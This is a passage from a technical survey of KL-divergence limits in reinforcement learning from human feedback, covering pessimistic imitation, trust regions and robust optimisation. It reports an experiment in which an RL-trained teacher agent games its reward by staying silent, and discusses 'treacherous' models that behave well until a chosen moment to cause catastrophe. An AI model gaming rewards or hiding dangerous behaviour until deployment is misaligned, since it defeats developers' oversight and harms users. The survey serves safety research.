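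They first tried the usual fixed per-token penalty, but couldn't find a strength that worked. A weak penalty had no effect once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning at all. They therefore built the limit into the policy. At each token, a trained layer on top of Mixtral outputs a modified distribution and sets what fraction of the remaining KL budget to use. The software then mixes this distribution with Mixtral's until the divergence equals that amount. The budget for a whole episode rose gradually from zero to either 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for just 24 tokens.

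The researchers trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore cover only agents that optimised successfully, and a typical training run might drift less.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and short turns fit more replies into the episode. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which used some of the budget once and made room for more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the spacing change or for guaranteed silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it trying to establish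 the same pattern and partly succeeded.

The researchers then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total divergence budget the same and trained the agents further. The average divergence per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Once the agent has used the divergence needed to switch to a new behaviour, a longer episode just contains more of that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

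They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare the teachers in pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats v. Mixtral | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10 nats v. Mixtral | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

The 95% margins are between 2 and 5 points, so the ranking is clear. More optimisation made the teacher both worse and simpler.

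The experiment supports several steps of the theoretical argument. Mixtral gave some probability to a simple pattern that a real teacher would hardly ever follow, the agent learned that pattern through reinforcement learning, and continuing it added little to the KL divergence. But the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons, as the researchers acknowledge. No outside event triggered the switch either, because the agent created the unusual situation with its own first silences. Mixtral also isn't a Bayesian mixture of programs, although its training minimises the same direction of KL divergence.

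It is harder to tell whether the imitation was at fault. Cohen and colleagues reason that 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and that a teacher would keep saying nothing in fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations. If so, the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. But this calculation assumes that the agent is silent in practically every episode, which was only partly true of the 10-nat agents. For an agent silent in half its episodes, the same argument would require silence in fewer than one in two billion real conversations. Nobody measured how often real teachers stay silent. A 10-nat budget could also make a one-in-a-million event the usual outcome even with a perfect reference, so some of the damage may come from the size of the budget and not from Mixtral's errors.

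### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The proposed remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator also keeps a posterior weight for every candidate model, but it doesn't average their predictions. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

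ν_α(a | history) = min over models ν in the top set of ν(a | history)

These minimums add up to less than one if the models disagree at all. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the trusted person to choose the action.

Suppose three models predict how a person would answer the question about mixing bleach and ammonia:

| | Weight | "No" | "Yes" | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | – |
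| Model B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Model C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Bayesian average | – | 0.87 | 0.13 | – |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.2 | – | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.05 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy that always answers "Yes" is only ln(1/0.13) ≈ 2.0 nats from the Bayesian average. At α = 0.2, model C is excluded because its weight is 0.1 of the total. One of the other two models assigns "Yes" zero probability, so the policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is infinite. At α = 0.05, all three models are included and no answer has positive probability under all of them, so the imitator always asks.

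Theorem 4 of the later paper states that if the true model μ of the trusted person is in the top set at every step, any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the trusted person. The proof takes one line. A minimum over a set that includes μ can't exceed μ's own probability, so

ν_α(a) ≤ μ(a), hence log [π(a)/ν_α(a)] ≥ log [π(a)/μ(a)]

and averaging over the agent's actions gives KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ). The inequality holds after every history, so it also holds for the maximum over observations. If the person would never do something, no policy with a finite divergence from the imitator will do it either. The guarantee therefore removes the problem of the missing triangle inequality. It doesn't make a budget as large as 10 nats safe, though.

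The theorem assumes that the true model is one of the imitator's candidates and that α is small enough to keep it in the top set. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9%. In the table, α = 0.2 would be too high if model C were the true one. It would exclude C, and the imitator would give "No" a probability of 0.9 even though the person would never say it.

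The reinforcement learner, like the imitator, must be able to ask for help. If it always has to act, it can't match an imitator whose action probabilities sum to 0.9, and it adds at least ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.1 nats of KL divergence at that step. Enough such steps would exhaust any budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the learner decline to act. They suggest giving unfinished histories a utility of zero, so that it has a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

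### How often it asks for help

An imitator that always asked for help would be perfectly safe and completely useless. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A|·(24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Since the sum is finite, requests have to become rarer over time, but they needn't stop. If θₜ were t^(−0.4), for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite and the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

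In a toy test of the imitator, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent picks each feature at random with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 candidate models across the three clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't follow the right probabilities. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help in roughly 4% of those.

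The proven bound, about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weight, is far too loose to predict this. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call its dependence on α and w disappointing and suggest that the person act alone for a while first. If models holding half the remaining weight mispredict the person's action at each step, the true model's weight doubles each time.

How fast the number of requests grows depends on treacherous models, which behave well until a chosen moment. The programs ν′ in Theorem 1 are examples. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post that announced the imitator, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a hard case. There are N models, one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. At each decision a different model disagrees with the rest, except at one unknown decision where all the wrong models agree on a catastrophe.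 An imitator that can't tell the models apart has to make a request every time, so the number of requests grows like 1/w. Christiano thought w could be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Michael Cohen agreed that the imitator could do no better in this case and that the bound he had proved was worse, but he found the case unrealistic because most wrong models would make mistakes early and lose their weight.

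Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched an algorithm for imitating a predictable person who chooses between two actions. If the harmful models hold a total prior weight of at most ε and the true model at least δ, it needs about log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests. The number of requests therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the harmful models' weight to the true model's, rather than on how small the true model's weight is. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* records a disagreement between Cohen and Christiano about this ratio. Cohen expected it to be small, because a treacherous program has to work out what the person would do and decide when to deviate, which should make it longer. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, and gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method hopeless. That ratio corresponds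 to a 100-bit difference in length, which would be unsurprising between models that are a trillion bits long.

Theorem 1 gives a reason to expect many requests. Whenever a simple new event occurs, the modified version of the true model predicts a sudden change of behaviour. If α is small enough to keep that version in the top set, the imitator must send the person a request. The person's answer then eliminates that version, but simple new events run out extremely slowly.

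### Guarantees without the ideal imitator

The pessimistic imitator has never been used as the reference policy for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to approximate it tractably. An obvious substitute is to train several networks and take the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data could all make the same mistake, and taking the minimum would not remove it.

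Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, present a related method that does run. It assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm picks a model at random, samples an output, and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

where the probabilities are those that the k models give to the output. After R rejections it gives no answer. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, whatever the definition of unsafe. With s = 1, the top of the fraction is the lowest probability among the models, as in the pessimistic imitator.

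Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. None of the accepted images contained a number. The algorithm gave no answer to 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and answered every prompt with R = 4. The test was easy because the two safe sources were the same image model and so agreed perfectly. With 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues warn that separately trained language models may overlap so little on long answers that the algorithm would rarely respond. It should work better for short answers, such as yes-or-no decisions.

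Another approach replaces Bayesian inference with the assumption that a mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in any similar one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can consult such a mentor and tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The paper proves that, even with this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. If the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking can both go to zero.

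The assumption about similar situations excludes the abrupt switches behind Theorem 1, because if only the time has changed, what the mentor did a moment ago is still nearly safe. But someone has to justify the assumption for each system, and in text a single word can reverse the meaning of a request. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to environments with lasting effects from actions and infinitely many states. They prove that both the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps.

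*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) keeps the top set but applies it to theories of the world instead of models of a person. If the true theory stays in the set, the true probability that an action causes harm is at most the highest probability assigned by any theory in the set. A guard could block actions for which this upper limit exceeds a threshold, without using a reference policy. It would still need a definition of harm and a set of candidate theories that includes the true one.

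### How much the theory applies to neural networks

The main objection to Theorem 1 is that real language models are not Solomonoff inductors. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is an ideal of careful, open-minded prediction, so its failure should worry people who are building increasingly careful predictors. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. But the proof relies on a mixture that gives every modified program ν′ a guaranteed weight. Christiano compares training a network to searching for the single most probable model, which wouldn't guarantee those programs any weight. After a new event, a network could give the dangerous behaviour much less or much more probability than the theorem requires. The theorem is therefore good evidence that better imitation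 won't automatically make a KL penalty safe, but we can't use it to predict how many nats a particular language model would allow.

The theorem also doesn't show that imitation is dangerous without reinforcement learning. A sample from the imitator follows π* with probability perhaps only 2^(−Δ), which is tiny if Δ is large. The danger comes from an optimiser that selects for that behaviour. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would be unlikely to cause human extinction.

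Other critics object to the remedy because it limits what an AI can achieve. In replies to a LessWrong post about Cohen and colleagues' work, one reader wrote that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does. People can recognise a cure for malaria even if finding it takes steps no person would have thought of, and a strict penalty might keep the AI from taking those steps.

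Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and don't offer a way to reach the best possible performance. A KL budget still allows some improvement on human performance. With 10 nats, an agent could reliably do what the trusted person manages once in 22,000 attempts. But with the same budget, it could also reliably make a mistake that the person makes once in 22,000 attempts, and only the reward determines which of the two the agent seeks.

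## Limiting the change at every state in each training update

The penalties and budgets described so far measure distance from a policy that stays fixed throughout training. A trust region instead limits how far each update can move the policy from the one that generated the latest data. The theory behind trust regions uses the worst-case KL divergence over all states, but the algorithms built on it mostly control an average or check only the states they sample.

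### Small updates can add up

The algorithm improves a policy using the results of actions taken by the old policy, π_old. Those results are a good guide to a new policy only if the new policy is similar to π_old, so the algorithm takes a small step, collects new data with the new policy, and repeats. The new policy becomes the next π_old, and the trust region moves with it. When RLHF uses PPO, PPO limits the change in each update, and the KL penalty limits the total distance from π_ref.

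As with the Kimi recipe, limiting each update doesn't limit the total distance, even if the limit holds in every state. Suppose the original model answers "Yes" to the bleach question once in a thousand times, and each update multiplies the odds of "Yes" by 1.22. Each update has a divergence of at most 0.005 nats. After 70 updates, the policy answers "Yes" 999 times in a thousand. The 70 divergences add up to about 0.1 nats, but the final policy is 6.9 nats from the original.

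### Where the maximum comes from

The advantage of an action is how much more reward the old policy earns, on average, if it takes that action now instead of acting as usual. An algorithm can estimate the gain from an update by taking the states that the old policy visited and adding up the discounted advantages of the new policy's actions there. Call this estimate L(π). It can be wrong because the new policy will visit other states. Schulman and colleagues proved that

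true gain ≥ L(π) − C · maxₛ KL(π_old(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)), where C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

and A_max is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. One way to derive the bound starts from α, the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state:

1. The old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. The new policy's probabilities differ from the old ones by at most 2α in total, so its average advantage is at most 2αA_max in size.
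2. Run the two policies side by side and let them choose the same action whenever possible. They differ at any given step with probability at most α, so they have reached different states by step t with probability at most αt.
3. The estimate for step t can therefore be wrong by at most 2 · αt · 2αA_max = 4α²tA_max. The discounted sum of t over all steps is γ/(1 − γ)², and α² is at most the maximum KL divergence.

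Steps 1 and 2 both need a limit that holds in every state, because the new policy might visit any of them often. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side of the bound can never reduce the true reward, since keeping the old policy gives a value of zero. Either direction of the KL divergence works here because, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* points out, Pinsker's inequality limits the same total variation distance in both cases.

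At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, so the maximum KL divergence would have to stay below about 0.000025 nats for the possible error to be smaller than A_max. Schulman and colleagues found that a penalty this strong would allow only very small steps, so they replaced it with a constraint. They constrained the average KL divergence because limiting the maximum would have required a separate constraint for every state. They call the average a heuristic and report that it performed about as well as the maximum in their experiments. Those experiments measured reward on simulated robots and Atari games, and a large change in a rare state would hardly affect that reward.

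### A bound that uses the average

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave the substitution a better justification. They proved that

true gain ≥ L(π) − [2γA_state/(1 − γ)²] · √(D_avg/2)

where D_avg is the average of KL(π‖π_old) over the old policy's states, and A_state is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any one state. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) had applied a bound based on average divergence to the same algorithm a year earlier. A maximum over states remains in A_state, but it now measures how much reward is at stake and no longer how far the policy has moved.

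In the running example, the policy changes by 20 nats in one state out of 10,000. The total variation distance in that state is almost 1, so at γ = 0.99 the original bound allows an error of 39,600 times A_max. The average KL divergence is 0.002 nats, and the bound that uses this average allows about 626 times A_max. Achiam and colleagues also give a version that uses the average total variation distance directly, which allows about 2 times A_max.

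This improvement is possible because the bound concerns average reward, which a rare state can barely affect. The bound doesn't limit what the policy does in that state. Achiam and colleagues wanted to train robots under safety constraints, such as a cap on the average of some cost. They prove that an update can exceed the cap by at most √(2δ)·γA_state/(1 − γ)², where δ is the limit on the average KL and A_state now refers to the cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1,400 times A_state. The proof therefore allows large violations, although their robots kept to the constraints much better than the bound guarantees.

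### Why long answers bring the problem back

Language-model training normally has no discount, so γ = 1 and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is infinite. For an answer of T tokens, however, the sum over steps is finite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no token's KL divergence exceeds δ, the error is at most T(T − 1)δ. With δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens, just under the largest possible reward, and 1,677 for 4,096 tokens. Li and colleagues use the 4,096-token figure to show that the classical bound gives a developer no useful information about a modern reasoning model.

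The policies differ even before an update, so developers can't avoid the problem by taking smaller steps. The program that generates the answers rounds its calculations differently from the program that trains the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, a rounding difference can change which sub-networks process a token. The token can then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. Asynchronous training adds another difference between the policies.

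### Tighter bounds and the claim of a guarantee

Li and colleagues reduce the estimated error by bounding the shift in states more carefully. The classical argument adds up the chance of a disagreement at each token, which gives a total proportional to the number of tokens so far. They instead add up the KL divergences, which the chain rule allows, and apply Pinsker's inequality once to the sum. The shift then grows only with the square root of the number of tokens. Alternatively, they limit the shift at every position by the KL divergence over the whole answer, D_seq. They compare the results for 4,096 tokens with δ = 0.0001 and D_seq = 0.01:

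| Bound | Formula | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 |
| Classical, with probabilities capped at 1 | – | 113.8 |
| Square-root shift | (4/3)·T^1.5·δ | 35.0 |
| Mixed, from KL | 2T·√(δ·D_seq) | 8.2 |
| Mixed, from total variation | 4T·(largest per token)·(whole answer) | 4.1 |

The last row assumes the developer has also measured total variation distances of at most 0.005 for any token and 0.05 for the whole answer.

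The guarantee is vacuous at the paper's own illustrative setting, because the reward can't exceed 1 and the best two limits are 8.2 and 4.1. The paper nonetheless describes its result as the first non-vacuous guarantee of improvement for long outputs. With D_seq at 0.01, the mixed KL bound falls below 1 only if the maximum per-token divergence is under about 0.0000015 nats or the answer is shorter than about 500 tokens. The total variation version falls below 1 for answers shorter than about 1,000 tokens.

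A much simpler calculation, which needs no maximum over states, gives more information here. If the total variation distance over whole answers is 0.05, the average reward can rise or fall by at most 0.05. Li and colleagues' condition guarantees improvement only if the estimated gain is above 4.1, even though the true gain can be at most 0.05.

They also write that every one of their bounds depends on the maximum per-token divergence. That claim is too strong, because their own "adaptive" bound multiplies the average total variation distance at each position by a factor that is never more than 1. Dropping that factor leaves a bound of four times the sum of the averages, which doesn't depend on the maximum. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove the same bound separately in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose one in 10,000 answers, each 4,096 tokens long, reaches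 a state where the policy has changed completely, and the policy is unchanged at every other state. The average-based bound on the error is 0.0004, while the classical bound exceeds 33 million.

### Discarding whole answers

Li and colleagues propose trust region masking to enforce a limit on the maximum divergence. The software stores the generating policy's probabilities for the full vocabulary at every token. Before each update, it computes the exact KL divergence from these probabilities to the training policy's. If the divergence at any token in an answer exceeds the threshold δ, the software leaves the whole answer out of the update. Li and colleagues argue that leaving out only that token wouldn't be enough, because the two policies would still differ at that token and everything after it.

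That objection also applies to leaving out the answer, since this doesn't change either policy. The mask checks only the contexts in the sampled answers, while the guarantee needs the limit to hold in every reachable context. The check also comes before the update, so it can't detect a change that the update makes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge most of this in a remark on their theorem. The mask removes nothing if the limit holds everywhere, but if the limit fails anywhere, the bound is invalid, and even a very low rejection rate doesn't make the masked estimate close to the full one. They think the mask is still useful for testing whether the limit holds and for removing noisy answers that could damage the model. They recommend keeping acceptance above 70%, but by their own reasoning a single rejected answer shows that the limit fails somewhere.

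An appendix gives a guarantee that doesn't assume the limit holds everywhere. It subtracts three terms from the guaranteed gain: the rejection rate, the total variation distance over whole answers, and a term for errors in the accepted answers. If the mask accepts answers whose log ratio is at most τ at every token, the error term includes a factor of about e^(τT). With τ = 0.01 and T = 4,096 tokens, this factor is more than 10¹⁷.

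Masking helps in practice. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2025 AIME. With PPO's usual clipping, the gap between the two programs' probabilities widened and the score fell. Training stayed stable with a limit of 0.05 on the maximum KL, and also with a limit of 0.001 on the average over the answer. A maximum limit of 0.1 and an average limit of 0.002 each failed alone but worked together, because the first removes outliers and the second restrains accumulated drift. The 0.05 limit on the maximum is 500 times the value in the theoretical example. With D_seq still at 0.01, the mixed bound would be 183, so the evidence for this threshold comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

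Long answers are more likely to fail the test. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the limit, independently of the others, the software keeps 90% of 1,000-token answers but only 14% of 20,000-token answers. This discourages long chains of reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest variants that average the deviations over the answer, but these no longer check the maximum directly.

### Masking single tokens by divergence

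Most language-model training relies on PPO's clipping, which is based on the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, the token no longer contributes to an update that would move it further out. Qi and colleagues show that this ratio is a poor measure of how much the whole distribution changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although less than 1% of the total probability has moved. PPO doesn't clip a token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81, even though 19% of the total probability has moved.

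Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), blocks a token's update if it would move the token's probability further from its value under the old policy and the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so DPPO compares only the sampled token with all the others combined. The total variation distance is then the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that also tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well.

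Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but methods without a trust region collapsed, even at the very low learning rates typical of this kind of training. A trust region also failed when the researchers centred it on probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those the generating program had used. This change alone made a stable DPPO run collapse.

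They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. It was enough to block updates from low-scoring answers in which a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 was too loose. These harmful updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, which is good evidence that a few large changes caused the instability, rather than the average change.

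A limit that stabilises training may still be a poor safeguard against rare behaviour. With a total variation threshold of 0.1, for example, DPPO would let a token's probability rise from one in a million to almost one in ten before blocking further increases. PPO's limit on the probability ratio would block them almost at once. Qi and colleagues regard the extra freedom for rare tokens as an advantage because it speeds up learning, as it did in their tests on mathematics.

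### Projecting each token's distribution

Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, replace clipping with an explicit limit on KL(π‖π_old) at each sampled position. If the network's new distribution, π̃, is outside the limit, the method finds the closest distribution inside it:

π(a|s) ∝ exp( [η·log π_old(a|s) + log π̃(a|s)] / (η + 1) )

η sets how far to move back towards the old policy, and the software searches for the value that just meets the limit. Suppose the old policy outputs "Yes" 0.1% of the time, the new network outputs it 50% of the time, and the limit is 0.05 nats. The projected policy then outputs "Yes" 2.3% of the time. If every update moves the policy as far towards "Yes" as the limit allows, the probability of "Yes" reaches about 47% after the fifth update.

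Projection has an advantage over clipping in training because a token outside the limit still contributes a gradient. But the limit applies to the projected distribution, and the network's own output can remain outside it. Becker and colleagues therefore add a loss term that pulls the network towards its projection. After training, they use the network without projection, so no hard limit applies to the outputs users receive. To save memory, they store only the most likely tokens, usually five to ten, which together hold 99.999% of the probability, and give all the others a small default value.

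On held-out problems from the mathematics dataset, Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO solved 69.1% with projection and 64.0% with clipping. GSPO, a variant that computes one ratio for a whole answer, reached 70.6% with projection but diverged with clipping and ended at 0%. Projection and clipping restrained about the same number of tokens, so the gain didn't come from restraining more of them. A looser KL limit lowered the final success rate, and a tighter one only slowed learning. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters but no mixture-of-experts models, where sudden changes in probability are most likely.

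### Training on stale data

Asynchronous training is a harder test, because the policy in training may be many updates ahead of the one that generated the answers. *Stale but Stable*, from July 2026, compares methods on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model when the program that produces answers receives new weights after every update or after every eight. Its method, SAT, keeps PPO's clipping but narrows the range for the tenth of tokens with the largest log ratios, and only on the side where the token is moving away from the old policy. A range of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 at the cutoff for that tenth, and shrinks further for larger log ratios.

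| Method | Best AIME 2024 score, lag 1 | Best score, lag 8 | Collapsed later at lag 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 30.17 | yes |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 31.46 | yes |
| GSPO with routing replay | 34.00 | 33.13 | no |
| DPPO | 33.96 | 32.71 | no |
| SAT with GSPO | 34.17 | 32.71 | no |
| SAT with GSPO and routing replay | 35.83 | 34.79 | no |

Routing replay makes the training program use the same sub-networks as the generating program. The paper reports that its best method beats DPPO by about two points, but only SAT used routing replay in that comparison. Without it, SAT and DPPO tie at lag 8. The paper also states that SAT places no hard limit on the policy, which can still move outside the clipping range, and that it leaves unsampled tokens unconstrained.

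SAT is strictest with large ratios, which are most common among rare tokens, while DPPO deliberately gives rare tokens more room. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, argue that the right limit depends on how uncertain the old policy was. Their method, ENTR, drops a token from the update if

(log ratio)² / (H + ε) > τ

where H is the entropy of the old policy's distribution at that position, ε is a small constant and τ is the threshold. Entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one token is almost certain. At a near-certain position, a tiny numerical mismatch in the probability of an unlikely token can produce a huge ratio that carries no useful information. At an uncertain position, a moderately large ratio is normal.

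On a web-research benchmark, models trained with ENTR answered 37.3% of questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for ordinary asynchronous GRPO and 38.6% for synchronous GRPO, whose steps took 2.6 times as long. Training with ENTR did not collapse at lags of up to 30 versions, though reward fell steadily as the lag grew. In a test on arithmetic problems with tools, the researchers set several filters to remove 0.07% of tokens at the start. A filter with a fixed range of ratios ended up removing 19% of tokens, and accuracy reached 65%, compared with 0.12% of tokens and 96% accuracy for ENTR.

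This rule is strictest where the old policy almost always gave the same answer. If the policy says "Yes" to the bleach question once in a thousand times, the entropy is about 0.008 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even choice. Ignoring ε, this makes the limit on the log ratio about nine times tighter than for an even choice. But the rule only drops tokens from an update and doesn't pull the policy back. If "Yes" becomes more common over many updates, the entropy rises and the limit loosens.

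## Formulations that aim at a worst-case guarantee

Pessimistic imitation, occupancy penalties and trust regions each strengthen one part of the KL penalty. In other methods, the designer chooses a set of possible changes, such as new mixes of prompts or errors in the reward, and prepares the policy for the worst one. These methods differ in which changes they allow and in what they limit. They more often limit the loss or the reward than the divergence from the reference policy.

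### The worst average near the training distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation replaces the average under the training distribution P with the largest average under any distribution Q near P. If "near" means KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, the allowed distributions form a KL ball of radius ρ. For any quantity f that depends on the state,

max over Q in the ball of E_Q[f] = min over η > 0 of { (1/η)·log E_P[exp(η·f)] + ρ/η }

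The right side, called the dual, replaces the left side's search over distributions with a search for a single number, η. It is never smaller than the left side, because every Q and η satisfy η·E_Q[f] ≤ log E_P[exp(η·f)] + KL(Q‖P). The worst distribution is P with each state's probability multiplied by exp(η·f) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal policy π* has the same form, with answers in place of states and the reward in place of f.

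Let f be the divergence between π and π_ref, and take the policy that differs from its reference by 20 nats in one state out of 10,000. The worst Q raises that state's share p until kl(p‖0.0001) equals ρ:

| Radius ρ | State's share under the worst Q | Worst average, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.0038 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 3.1 |
| 9.21 | 1 | 20 |

At ρ = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, the ball includes the distribution that puts all its probability on the bad state, so the worst average equals the maximum.

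A limit on this worst average would constrain divergence in rare states far more tightly than a limit on the ordinary average does. If a developer could keep the worst average below 0.1 nats for ρ = 1, the divergence in a state with a probability of one in 10,000 could be at most 0.64 nats, whereas an ordinary average of 0.1 nats allows 1,000. For a state with a probability of one in a trillion, the maximum would be about 2.35 nats.

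It is hard to check whether the limit holds, because the dual needs the average of exp(η·f) under P, and an estimate from a batch of 512 prompts won't reflect the bad state if the batch misses it. A KL ball also excludes any Q that includes a prompt with zero probability under P, because KL(Q‖P) is then infinite. A Wasserstein ball can include new prompts that resemble old ones, because Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move, for example between numerical representations of texts.

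### Robust training of language models

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a policy to maximise

min over D with TV(D, D_train) ≤ ρ of E_{x∼D, y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) − β·log (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ]

TV is the total variation distance, so at ρ = 0.1 the adversary can move a tenth of the probability to other prompts. The worst case here includes the KL penalty, but the objective doesn't control the largest divergence, because the adversary favours prompts with a low reward after the penalty. At β = 0.05, a divergence of 20 nats lowers the reward by one point. If the policy diverges that far on a prompt because the reward model overrates the new behaviour by two points, the prompt's reward after the penalty is higher than before, and the adversary moves probability away from it.

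In practice the software can only reweight the prompts in each batch. The convergence proof for the policy assumes that every prompt's probability is at least some fixed positive value. Under the same assumption, an ordinary average also bounds the maximum.

The researchers trained models based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. For Gemma, the robust reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, rose from 72.3% to 72.9% at ρ = 0.2, but fell to 61.0% at ρ = 0.4 and to 46.4%, close to chance, at ρ = 1. A ball of radius 1 contains every distribution, so training at that setting depends only on the worst example in each batch, which in preference data may well be mislabelled. At ρ = 0.1, the policies' accuracy on two sets of questions from outside the training data rose slightly, from 66.9% to 68.1% and from 59.9% to 61.6%.

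Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, apply the dual formula to parts of an answer. They cut each sampled answer into at most eight spans, at tokens to which the model had assigned low probability, and compute the average PPO loss in each span. The update then gives extra weight to the spans with the highest losses, keeping the weights within a KL ball of radius 0.01 or a χ² ball of radius 0.1. Compared with the same training without reweighting, Llama3-8B gained 4.4 points on competition mathematics problems and Qwen3-8B gained 2.7 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave the same gain on LiveCodeBench, and the KL version lost 2.4 points on HumanEval, another programming test. Training took about 17% longer with the method.

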